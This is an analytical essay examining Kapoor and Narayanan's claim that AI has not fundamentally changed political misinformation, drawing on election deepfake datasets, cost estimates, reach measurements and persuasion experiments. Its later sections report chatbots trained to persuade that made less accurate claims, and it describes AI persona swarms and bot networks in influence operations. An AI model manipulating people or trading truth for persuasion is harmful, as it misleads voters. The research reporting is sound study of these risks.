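# Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that political misinformation is not an AI problem

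## The essay and its 78 cases

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton University. In December 2024 they published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They reviewed 78 recorded uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation. By misinformation they mean outright false information, not slanted framing of true facts.

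Many people had expected worse. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was amplifying it. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. US intelligence officials also expected AI to help influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to shift public opinion, commonly run by states and hired firms. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) note in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that six weeks before the US presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would spread misleading information.

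Kapoor and Narayanan had doubted such forecasts since at least March 2023. Meta had just announced LLaMA, a large language model (a system that generates text) intended only for researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), a post on their newsletter, they argued that no surge of disinformation would follow, because lies were already cheap to produce. Slightly weaker models had been public for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use outside one research study. They acknowledged that they could be wrong and proposed a test: if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months, people should rethink the risk. They also said that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from such models.

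### The argument in steps

The 2024 argument runs as follows.

1. About half of the recorded uses of AI in the 2024 elections did not aim to deceive anyone.
2. The deceptive items had a low replacement cost, meaning that equivalent content would have cost little to make without AI.
3. Production is not the limiting step, the stage of an operation that determines how much it achieves. Reach, the number of people who actually see a piece of content, matters more, and AI does not make reach cheaper.
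4. Falsehoods spread because of demand for misinformation: people's readiness to seek out, accept and pass on falsehoods that fit what they already believe. Where demand is saturated, the people who want such content already have as much as they will consume, and more supply adds little.
5. People who disagree with a message are extremely hard to convince with false information, whether or not AI produced it.
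6. Curbing AI will therefore do little to improve what voters read and see. That depends on changes to institutions, including the press.

The 78 cases are evidence only about steps 1 and 2. For the other steps, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on reasoning about audiences and on a history of false alarms, which they trace back to a 1912 bill in the US Congress that would have made it a crime to retouch photographs without the subject's consent.

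Kapoor and Narayanan also set aside several harms that they call real. These include nonconsensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, and the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. Donald Trump sought this advantage in 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had produced a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). Kapoor and Narayanan also exclude financial scams that use politicians' faces. They accept that a more sophisticated video could fool more scam victims, but they do not concede the same for political misinformation.

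### Counting deceptive intent

The cases come from WIRED magazine's AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI for political content during 2024. For each entry, Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether somebody meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate saying something he never said as deceptive, but not parody or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. They also classed chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions as non-deceptive because nobody intends those errors, though they grant that the answers can mislead voters.

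By this rule, 39 of the 78 cases involved no deceptive intent. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve their campaign material rather than mislead voters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them at meetings, with voters' knowledge. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars as presenters to avoid government retribution.

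Four of the 39 deceptive cases were scams. Without them, 39 of the remaining 74 cases, or 53%, were not deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most AI use was not deceptive, and later published a correction giving the fraction both with and without the scams.

Their coding sheet, *WIRED data*, is public, and a few of the judgements in it are debatable. Two examples are a video that falsely showed the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister and a pornographic deepfake of the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both of which they coded as non-deceptive. Recoding both would make 41 of the 78 cases deceptive, so their figure of "about half" would still hold.

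A bigger problem is that readers may take "non-deceptive" to mean harmless. The sheet has several rows for hateful AI images from far-right parties in France, Italy and Germany, all classed as non-deceptive, which is correct in a study of false information. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body, looked at harm instead in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). It gathered 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found that AI reportedly played a harmful role in 69% of the incidents. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) replaces the two-way split with seven practices, using cases from two tracking projects, and separates defaming and impersonation from disinforming.

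### What the fakes would have cost without AI

To test whether the 39 deceptive items needed AI, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each would have cost to make with a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert. Their estimates were a few hundred dollars at most for each item. Most of the prices in *WIRED data* are freelance rates of around $200 an hour for a voice actor and $50 to $60 for a video or photo editor. Nobody made the substitutes to test whether they would have been as convincing. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated in fact featured a hired stage actor, so it needed no substitute.

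The best-known case is a January 2024 robocall in which New Hampshire voters heard what sounded like President Joe Biden asking them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, had cloned the voice, which by his account took 20 minutes and $1. *WIRED data* lists a Biden impersonator at $200 an hour. On those figures, AI cut the cost two-hundredfold, a saving of $199. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered the recording, saved less because he paid Carpenter $150, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls*. These amounts are trivial compared with the $6 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission imposed for the call.

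Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the call did much, because they think a listener would have had to believe the president was calling in person. They seem to overlook that American campaigns routinely send out recorded messages in a politician's voice. A listener only had to mistake the call for one of these.

Their other worked example is a set of images that Trump shared on Truth Social, which implied that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were flocking to his rallies. Many of the women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts were AI-generated, and one of those images was labeled "satire". But two of the pictures were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift, and the image of Swift asking people to vote for him may have been made with ordinary editing software. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that a non-AI version would have cost $200, the price of making some T-shirts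 and giving them away at a rally. That substitute looks fully adequate, because a photograph of real people in real shirts would have supported the same false impression.

### Cheap fakes and deepfakes

Most people who spread visual falsehoods in 2024 used cheap fakes, which are deceptive media made without AI by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. One video slowed Harris's speech until she seemed to slur her words. Another cut the word "not" from a speech in which Gandhi said Narendra Modi would not win, so that Gandhi appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

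For the United States, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an educational organisation that had found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In its final review, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, the project found AI in only 6% of the 941 falsehoods it catalogued. In 147 of them, the author simply asserted the claim without offering any evidence, real or fake. For India, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a fact-checking organisation that found a ratio of about ten to one. Jacob's (2024) figures are consistent with this. Of 258 election fact-checks by the Indian outlet BOOM, 12 involved AI fabrications and 111 involved old or unrelated footage. In Bangladesh the ratio of cheap fakes to AI content was over twenty to one.

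These counts cover what fact-checkers examined, which is quite different from what voters saw. They may also overrepresent cheap fakes, because a reverse image search can often find the original of a recycled photograph, while an AI image has no original.

The Bangladeshi figure is also out of date. By 2025 about one in ten political fact-checks there involved AI, as Raso found for the research group Dismislab. Before the national election of February 2026, The Daily Star identified nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026). A later Global Voices article, *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026), calls it the country's first "AI-saturated" election. These findings mean that the 2024 ratios describe only that year, but they don't refute the replacement-cost estimates, since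 forgers may simply have switched to a more convenient tool.

### The cases nobody caught

A list of known cases leaves out every fake that nobody recognised. A reader who writes for WIRED made this complaint in the comments on the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and called the magazine's own dataset fun but academically useless. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded in a note that the total might be small because entries were missing, but they added that other trackers had found similar numbers. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries, even though it had started collecting in September 2023.

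That reply is weaker than it looks, because the German Marshall Fund and WIRED both drew on the same pool of publicly reported cases. The fund's *Spitting Images* lists a fake only after news media, experts or fact-checkers have paid attention to it, counts a whole campaign of related fakes as one entry, and excludes AI-written text. More intensive searches find more cases. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a review of 1,536 news articles found 62 AI-related cases in India alone in the first half of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's sheet has ten rows for India.

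Brennen and colleagues collected only 71 examples in their own archive at New York University. They say this is partly because political consultants sent in very little. Meta and Google also label some AI content in political advertisements but leave the label out of the data that researchers can download, so assistants had to look through the advertisements by eye for a small grey line of text. The team agrees that the worst predictions failed, but considers the claim that "political misinformation is not an AI problem" as premature as the panic was.

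AI errors helped reveal the known text operations. Voice of America's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) describes 464 accounts on X that shared 650,000 posts in support of Rwanda's government. Researchers at Clemson University exposed the use of AI after ChatGPT leaked some of the messages it had been asked to generate. Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'* (2024) reports that the same university found 686 accounts that had published 130,000 posts about the US election. Many of those accounts gave themselves away when they "broke" and mentioned being AI, according to Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. This American network is not among the 78 cases.

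In 2023, a colleague asked Kapoor and Narayanan whether malicious use might be systematically harder to detect than harmless misuse. They thought this implausible, because software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk and because evading detection might cost more than writing by hand. The Clemson cases make that answer look optimistic, since detection depended so heavily on the operators' own mistakes. Still, when millions of people see a fake, any of them can report it. There are probably many undetected cases, but it is harder to believe that many of them were influential.

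### Thousands of variants

Pricing items one at a time works much better for a robocall, where every listener hears the same recording, than for a network of fake accounts. For the Rwandan operation, *WIRED data* lists a synonym-generating tool at $99 a year and an editor at $9 to $24 a page, which is hard to reconcile with 650,000 posts. When the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the essay in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (2025), a reader objected in a comment that "cheap without AI" does not mean "just as easy without AI", because speed and labour matter as well as money.

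In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda firms to estimate that a short post written by a person costs $0.44 on average, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91. A language model produced one for about a cent at 2023 prices.

Most operators would want a person to review the output, so the saving depends on two quantities. Let α be how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and p the share of drafts that are usable. Ignoring the small cost of running the model, AI is cheaper whenever α > 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, AI saves money if more than one draft in four is usable. Musser estimated the saving at up to 70% for a highly reliable model.

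The following illustrative calculation applies his averages to a modest campaign and to one the size of the American network on X, as if every post were new.

| Method | Per post | 10,000 posts | 130,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes every post | $0.44 | $4,400 | $57,200 |
| AI drafts, person reviews (70% saving) | $0.13 | $1,320 | $17,160 |
| AI alone | $0.01 | $100 | $1,300 |

The figure of "a few hundred dollars" is therefore right for a single item but too low for a campaign. The difference matters little to a state, which could easily afford $57,200, but a volunteer group or a small party might not be able to raise that much.

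Real operations produce more once they have AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site switched from copying articles to rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time.

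Producing more content does not necessarily increase influence, so Kapoor and Narayanan can still rely on their claim about reach. OpenAI investigated the Rwandan network for *Rwandan election content* (2024) and found no post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Some hashtags the network pushed did at times enter the top ten trends on X in Rwanda, although other accounts were also using them.

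### Another explanation for the shortage of deepfakes

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the 2024 elections in both places. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content for a living.

Daepp and colleagues' findings support step 1. Deception was not the main use of AI in either place. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious. One consultant said his team had deliberately made a candidate's image cartoonish, because people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real. The researchers reserve the word "deepfake" for portrayals that are both derogatory and covert, and they saw few. They also cite Kapoor and Narayanan for the point that older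 methods could often produce realistic fakes.

They disagree about why deceptive fakes were scarce. They say the restraints are legal risk, reputation, and social context, meaning a fake has to fit what people already find plausible. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an Indian AI company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a scandal over a fake video of an actress, and later put a visible watermark on his work. A marketing entrepreneur said he would get no more work if people in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs after the company began to charge $1 a month. Almost anyone could afford the fee, but paying it tied users to an identifiable account.

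Daepp and colleagues count Kapoor and Narayanan among the writers who explain the scarcity of political fakes by quality, cost and distribution. This slightly misstates the replacement-cost argument, which is that AI saves a forger little, not that it is too expensive. Daepp and colleagues' better evidence is that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements did multiply in Taiwan and India, with the same technology and on many of the same platforms. Cost and distribution alone do not explain why those fakes spread while political ones stayed rare. Scammers are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect, and makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or unenforced. Kapoor and Narayanan had excluded both scams and sexual deepfakes from their essay.

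Nearly all the interview participants were experts or insiders, and creators have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they turn down unethical work. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan. But the findings have some support from the United States, where sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered there.

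Legal and reputational risks deter a local influencer or a party with a reputation to protect, but do little to deter people who post anonymously or operate from abroad. Those people gain most from what Daepp and colleagues regard as AI's real advantages: posts varied enough to escape spam detection, quick conversion of text into video, and fluent work in foreign languages. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about repealing the laws against political deepfakes. Repeal should change almost nothing if AI saves forgers little and demand is already saturated, but it should lead to more deepfakes if fear of prosecution has been deterring forgers.

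## Why reach and demand may matter more than production

Even if fear of prosecution keeps political deepfakes rare, and repealing the laws would bring many more, Kapoor and Narayanan would expect little to change, because reach and demand would limit the effect of the extra fakes.

### The Pentagon hoax

In a June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI "does nothing to reduce this cost". Their example was an AI-generated image posted with a false report of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars blurring into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the report. It still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market.

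Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the account that posted the image. The account's blue check mark on Twitter made it look like a legitimate news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted the image. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, and that a digital artist could have made a much better fake in ten minutes.

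The Pentagon hoax is good evidence that reach was the main constraint. But it also shows that reaching people can become easier without AI, since Twitter had made verified accounts easy to get. It fits the argument about demand less well, because the investors who sold shares presumably had no partisan wish to believe that someone had bombed the Pentagon.

The same essay offers a partial answer to Daepp and colleagues, who asked why scams and sexual deepfakes multiplied while political fakes stayed rare. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that scams and sexual deepfakes can cause harm without wide distribution. A sexual image can hurt its victim even if only a few people see it, and a telephone scammer needs just one person to believe the call. A political fake usually has to reach thousands of voters. This does not explain scam advertisements, because their makers seek a large audience.

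### Reach multiplied by effect

The argument about reach rests on a simple relation:

total effect = people reached × average effect per person

The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

| Fake | People reached | Share who change their minds | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, posted by a small account | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Convincing, posted by a small account | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
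| Crude, posted by a large account | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 |

Tripling the persuasiveness of the fake adds 40 people, while moving it to the large account adds 19,980. Real differences in reach are at least this big. Most posts get almost no attention, but some AI-generated videos had tens of millions of views by 2023. Persuasiveness has much less room to vary, because no message can persuade more than 100% of its audience and political messages rarely come close.

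In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collect evidence that these effects are small. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the campaign changed turnout only slightly. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they don't show how voters would react to a shocking fake recording they believed was real.

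The number of people reached depends on how many items somebody posts and on the average audience of each item. If the average audience stayed the same, a hundred times as many posts would reach up to a hundred times as many people. Kapoor and Narayanan must therefore also claim that each item's audience shrinks as the number of items grows. Simon and Altay give one reason to expect this, which is that people have limited time and already see more political messages during an election than they can take in. Kapoor and Narayanan's other reason is demand.

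### Who wants false information

In their 2024 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe misinformation as a market in which consumers already agree with the message. These consumers are less sceptical of claims that suit them and may share them even when they know they are false. Additional falsehoods compete "for the same eyeballs", and the main consumers are a small group of partisans who already see a lot of misinformation. This would also explain why cheap fakes do so well, since people who want to believe a claim do not need a high-quality video.

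Simon and Altay make the same argument with more evidence. People with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and the people most susceptible to misinformation search for it. Some people share a dubious story because it would be interesting if true, and others because they feel that society denies them respect and want to disrupt it. Simon and Altay also quote a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, which found "low exposure to false and inflammatory content", concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it.

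Simon and Altay conclude that extra misinformation can only matter if there is unmet demand or a shortage of content, and they see neither. The internet already holds a lot of false material that hardly anyone looks at.

This evidence is strong on who consumes misinformation but weaker on what they do afterward. A falsehood that changes nobody's vote could still lead a committed partisan to harass an election official.

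### Where demand may not be saturated

Kapoor and Narayanan say their claim may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the leading parties are about equally able to reach voters and demand is therefore already saturated. The 2024 US presidential election fits this description well.

The argument fits other contests less well. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so party loyalty gives voters little reason to prefer a falsehood about one candidate over one about another. The New Hampshire robocall targeted a primary. Local races often get little news coverage, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages circulate. However, they see no reason why it would do better there than other content. They also restrict their argument to broadly democratic countries.

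Demand may be most saturated in close races, but these are also the races where the fewest votes can change the result, which works against the claim.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that, as far as they know, AI misinformation had much less impact than people feared in every country that voted in 2024. One of their examples is Indonesia, where supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons to make him look likeable. He won the presidency. The cartoons were not outright false, so they fall outside the essay's definition of misinformation, but they may well have influenced more voters than any deepfake did.

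The most common counterexample comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. It spread during the legal pre-election silence, which made a public rebuttal harder. Robert Fico's party Smer won, and some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake.

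Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik dispute that account in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). They consider the recording's effect on the election result uncertain and give an explanation based on demand, stressing that many Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation.

Smer's lead of about five percentage points also makes it unlikely that the recording decided the election. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If one listener in ten had switched, a quarter of the voters would have had to hear it, and at a rate of one in fifty, the whole electorate would not have been enough. The recording may still have lost Šimečka some votes, which could have mattered in a closer race.

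### What Canadians saw in 2025

Lists of notable cases don't measure how much AI content circulates or how many people see it. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, which included election day, and ran the images through a detector. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including jokes and art.

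The detector flagged 5.9% of the images, or about 11,000, while WIRED recorded only 78 cases worldwide in 2024. The gap confirms that such lists miss nearly all AI content. However, about half of the flagged images were benign or had nothing to do with politics.

The flagged images also had very little reach. They made up 7.9% of the images on X but received only 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged post got roughly a seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged post. Politically harmful ones received 0.1% of all views. Most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes had modest followings, while accounts with large followings posted few. This is what one would expect from Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since AI made it easy for small accounts to produce images but did not give them an audience.

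In a check on 1,220 images, the detector recognised 77.9% of the fakes and 99.2% of the real pictures. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the true share of AI images was about 6.6%, and about one flagged image in eight was real. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion about reach. The study's scope is a bigger limitation, since it covers images on three platforms and leaves out video, television and private messages.

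One result fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument less well. Livernoche and colleagues classed images that imitated realistic photographs or news pictures as "fabricated". These were less common, but they received more views than most other kinds of political deepfake. The researchers conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications and not from a large number of fakes. Simon and Altay, by contrast, expect quality to matter little, because a crude fake is good enough for people who want to believe it. The Canadian data cannot settle this, since the realistic images may have come from larger accounts or dealt with bigger news stories. If realism does attract viewers, better image generators would increase the reach of fakes as well as lower the cost of making them.

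### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns with money can buy reach, and in the 2026 US midterms many bought it for content made with AI. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made advertisements, with about $20 million spent on them. By 11 October it had found 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at $187 million and reported that groups affiliated with the Republicans had run 90% of the advertisements.

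These totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's staff look for news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and they miss advertisements in which its use is hard to see (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Even so, the known AI advertisements were a small part of the campaign. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) gives an October estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so $187 million is less than 2% of the total.

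The spending figures also do not measure misinformation. The Wesleyan count includes any advertisement made partly with AI, even one that only uses it to replace stock footage of a handshake. The most discussed advertisement came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. Rogelberg calls its monologue fabricated, but Dale Leal says it quotes remarks Talarico made and puts them in an absurd setting. On Dale Leal's account, the advertisement is closer to slanted framing than to outright falsehood. Its AI notice appeared only from the 20-second mark. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI videos mocking Talarico, and PolitiFact noted that the events in them were not real.

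Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, but he still won. His victory makes a huge effect from the fakes implausible, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because he might have won by more without them. Republicans also lost many other races for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

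The midterms also support the claim about distribution. AI had made video production very cheap, but campaigns still paid $187 million to show the resulting videos to voters. Much of that money would presumably have bought airtime for conventional advertisements if AI had not existed. However, the low view counts in Canada don't show what happens when a rich sponsor pays for an audience.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an advertisement as AI-made. He also fears that some voters will stop believing anything. Such distrust is hard to fit into the argument about demand, because it could affect people who never wanted the false content.

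### Can AI make distribution cheaper?

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 statement that AI does "nothing" to reduce the cost of distribution is too strong, as another passage in the same essay suggests. They write that on platforms such as TikTok, where an algorithm selects what people see, the content matters rather than its creator. A person without followers can then reach millions if one video does well, and cheap production allows more attempts.

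Suppose each video has a one in 10,000 chance of going viral, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n videos goes viral is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 videos and 63% for 10,000. Real platforms reduce these odds by removing spam and near-duplicates, but AI can make the videos more varied.

Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* raised the related worry that language models could write posts that get past automated moderation. It predicted that the problem would be worst for smaller platforms that judge posts mainly by their text. Large companies also check where a post comes from and how the account behaves, and better writing does not disguise either.

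In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of AI-run personas that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to the people they talk to. Such personas could join existing communities and make it look as if many independent people agreed on something. They would bring their own audience, and the apparent agreement could make a message more convincing. But the paper warns about what such systems could do, and the known networks, such as the Rwandan one, have been much less impressive.

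Another way to reach people is through an outlet that already has an audience. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that used fake journalists to target real news outlets with fabricated stories. If an outlet published such a story, it would reach readers who trust that outlet. Simon and Altay argue that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, and that a poor video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than an excellent one shared by an ordinary user. The Iranian approach tries to get around this obstacle. It still depends on editors failing to check a story, and forgers deceived editors long before AI. AI adds the ability to approach many outlets with a different, fluently written story for each.

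AI can lower some distribution costs, but the effects may not be large. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan and colleagues expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the Canadian measurements.

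Nyhan and colleagues do expect larger effects in two areas. The first is among actors with less capacity, for whom AI loosens the limits on production and monitoring. This is an exception to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because production can be the limiting step for a small group that could not otherwise afford writers or video editors. American campaigns show early signs of this. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and found that challengers produced significantly more AI content than incumbents. Money may not be the only reason, since challengers may also be more willing to take risks.

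The second area is state control over AI development, through which a government could build its preferred narratives into AI systems. A chatbot with such a bias would not have to compete for space in anyone's feed, because users come to it with questions.

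## Whether chatbots can persuade people who disagree

A biased chatbot would still have to change its users' minds. In their 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a message's in-group, who already agree with its broad intent, from its out-group, who do not. They write that it will be "extremely hard to convince out-group members of false information", and that this holds "regardless of AI use".

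In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan warned on AI as Normal Technology that personalised conversation could be used for fraud as well as disinformation. They drew on two papers which argued that such a conversation can be much more persuasive than a single message sent to everyone. Their 2024 essay does not mention the warning.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to persuasion in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that shares its name with their newsletter. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", because they think skilled people are already close to the best possible performance at this task.

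An experiment would count against this prediction only if it showed AI clearly beating trained persuaders, preferably teams of them using simple software. The people persuaded would also have to make a sacrifice, not just report a new opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan discounted in advance a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. They admit that the prediction is imprecise, since they do not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

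The prediction also differs from the 2024 claim because it compares AI with people. It could be true even if both easily persuaded opponents.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated the statement again.

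A conversation shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. This supports half of what Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023. The other half, about personalisation, received much less support, since giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

Training and instructions mattered far more. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. In the most successful training method, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence increased the effect by up to 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

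The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

People who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average. The researchers estimated a shift of 26.5 points for a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. These shifts are large partly because a person who starts at 20 has more room to move up than one who starts at 80, but people who disagreed clearly could be persuaded. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

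### AI against expert persuaders

None of this shows whether a skilled person would have done just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by pairing participants live with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. Each pair discussed one of ten British policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

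The researchers tried hard to give the humans a good chance. All but the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also let the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
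| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, based on a slightly different estimate from the one in the table.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. The AI apparently won by making more claims, and its messages were no more persuasive than a debater's once they were equally short.

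Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that limits on human speed do not matter in most areas. Persuasion by text seems to be an exception, but the experiment did not test the opponents they had in mind. The debaters worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. A team with ready-made arguments might have come closer to the AI's output.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, the group most relevant to the 2024 claim, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These are raw shares, and some people near the middle of the scale would probably have crossed it without any persuasion, but that doesn't affect the 16.5-point difference between AI and humans. On these policies, opponents were not extremely hard to convince, and using AI made a substantial difference.

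When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before polling day or talk to them repeatedly, though none of these experiments tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

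### Donations and petitions

In the last experiment of the same study, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

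*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the 2025 essay, had already called the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

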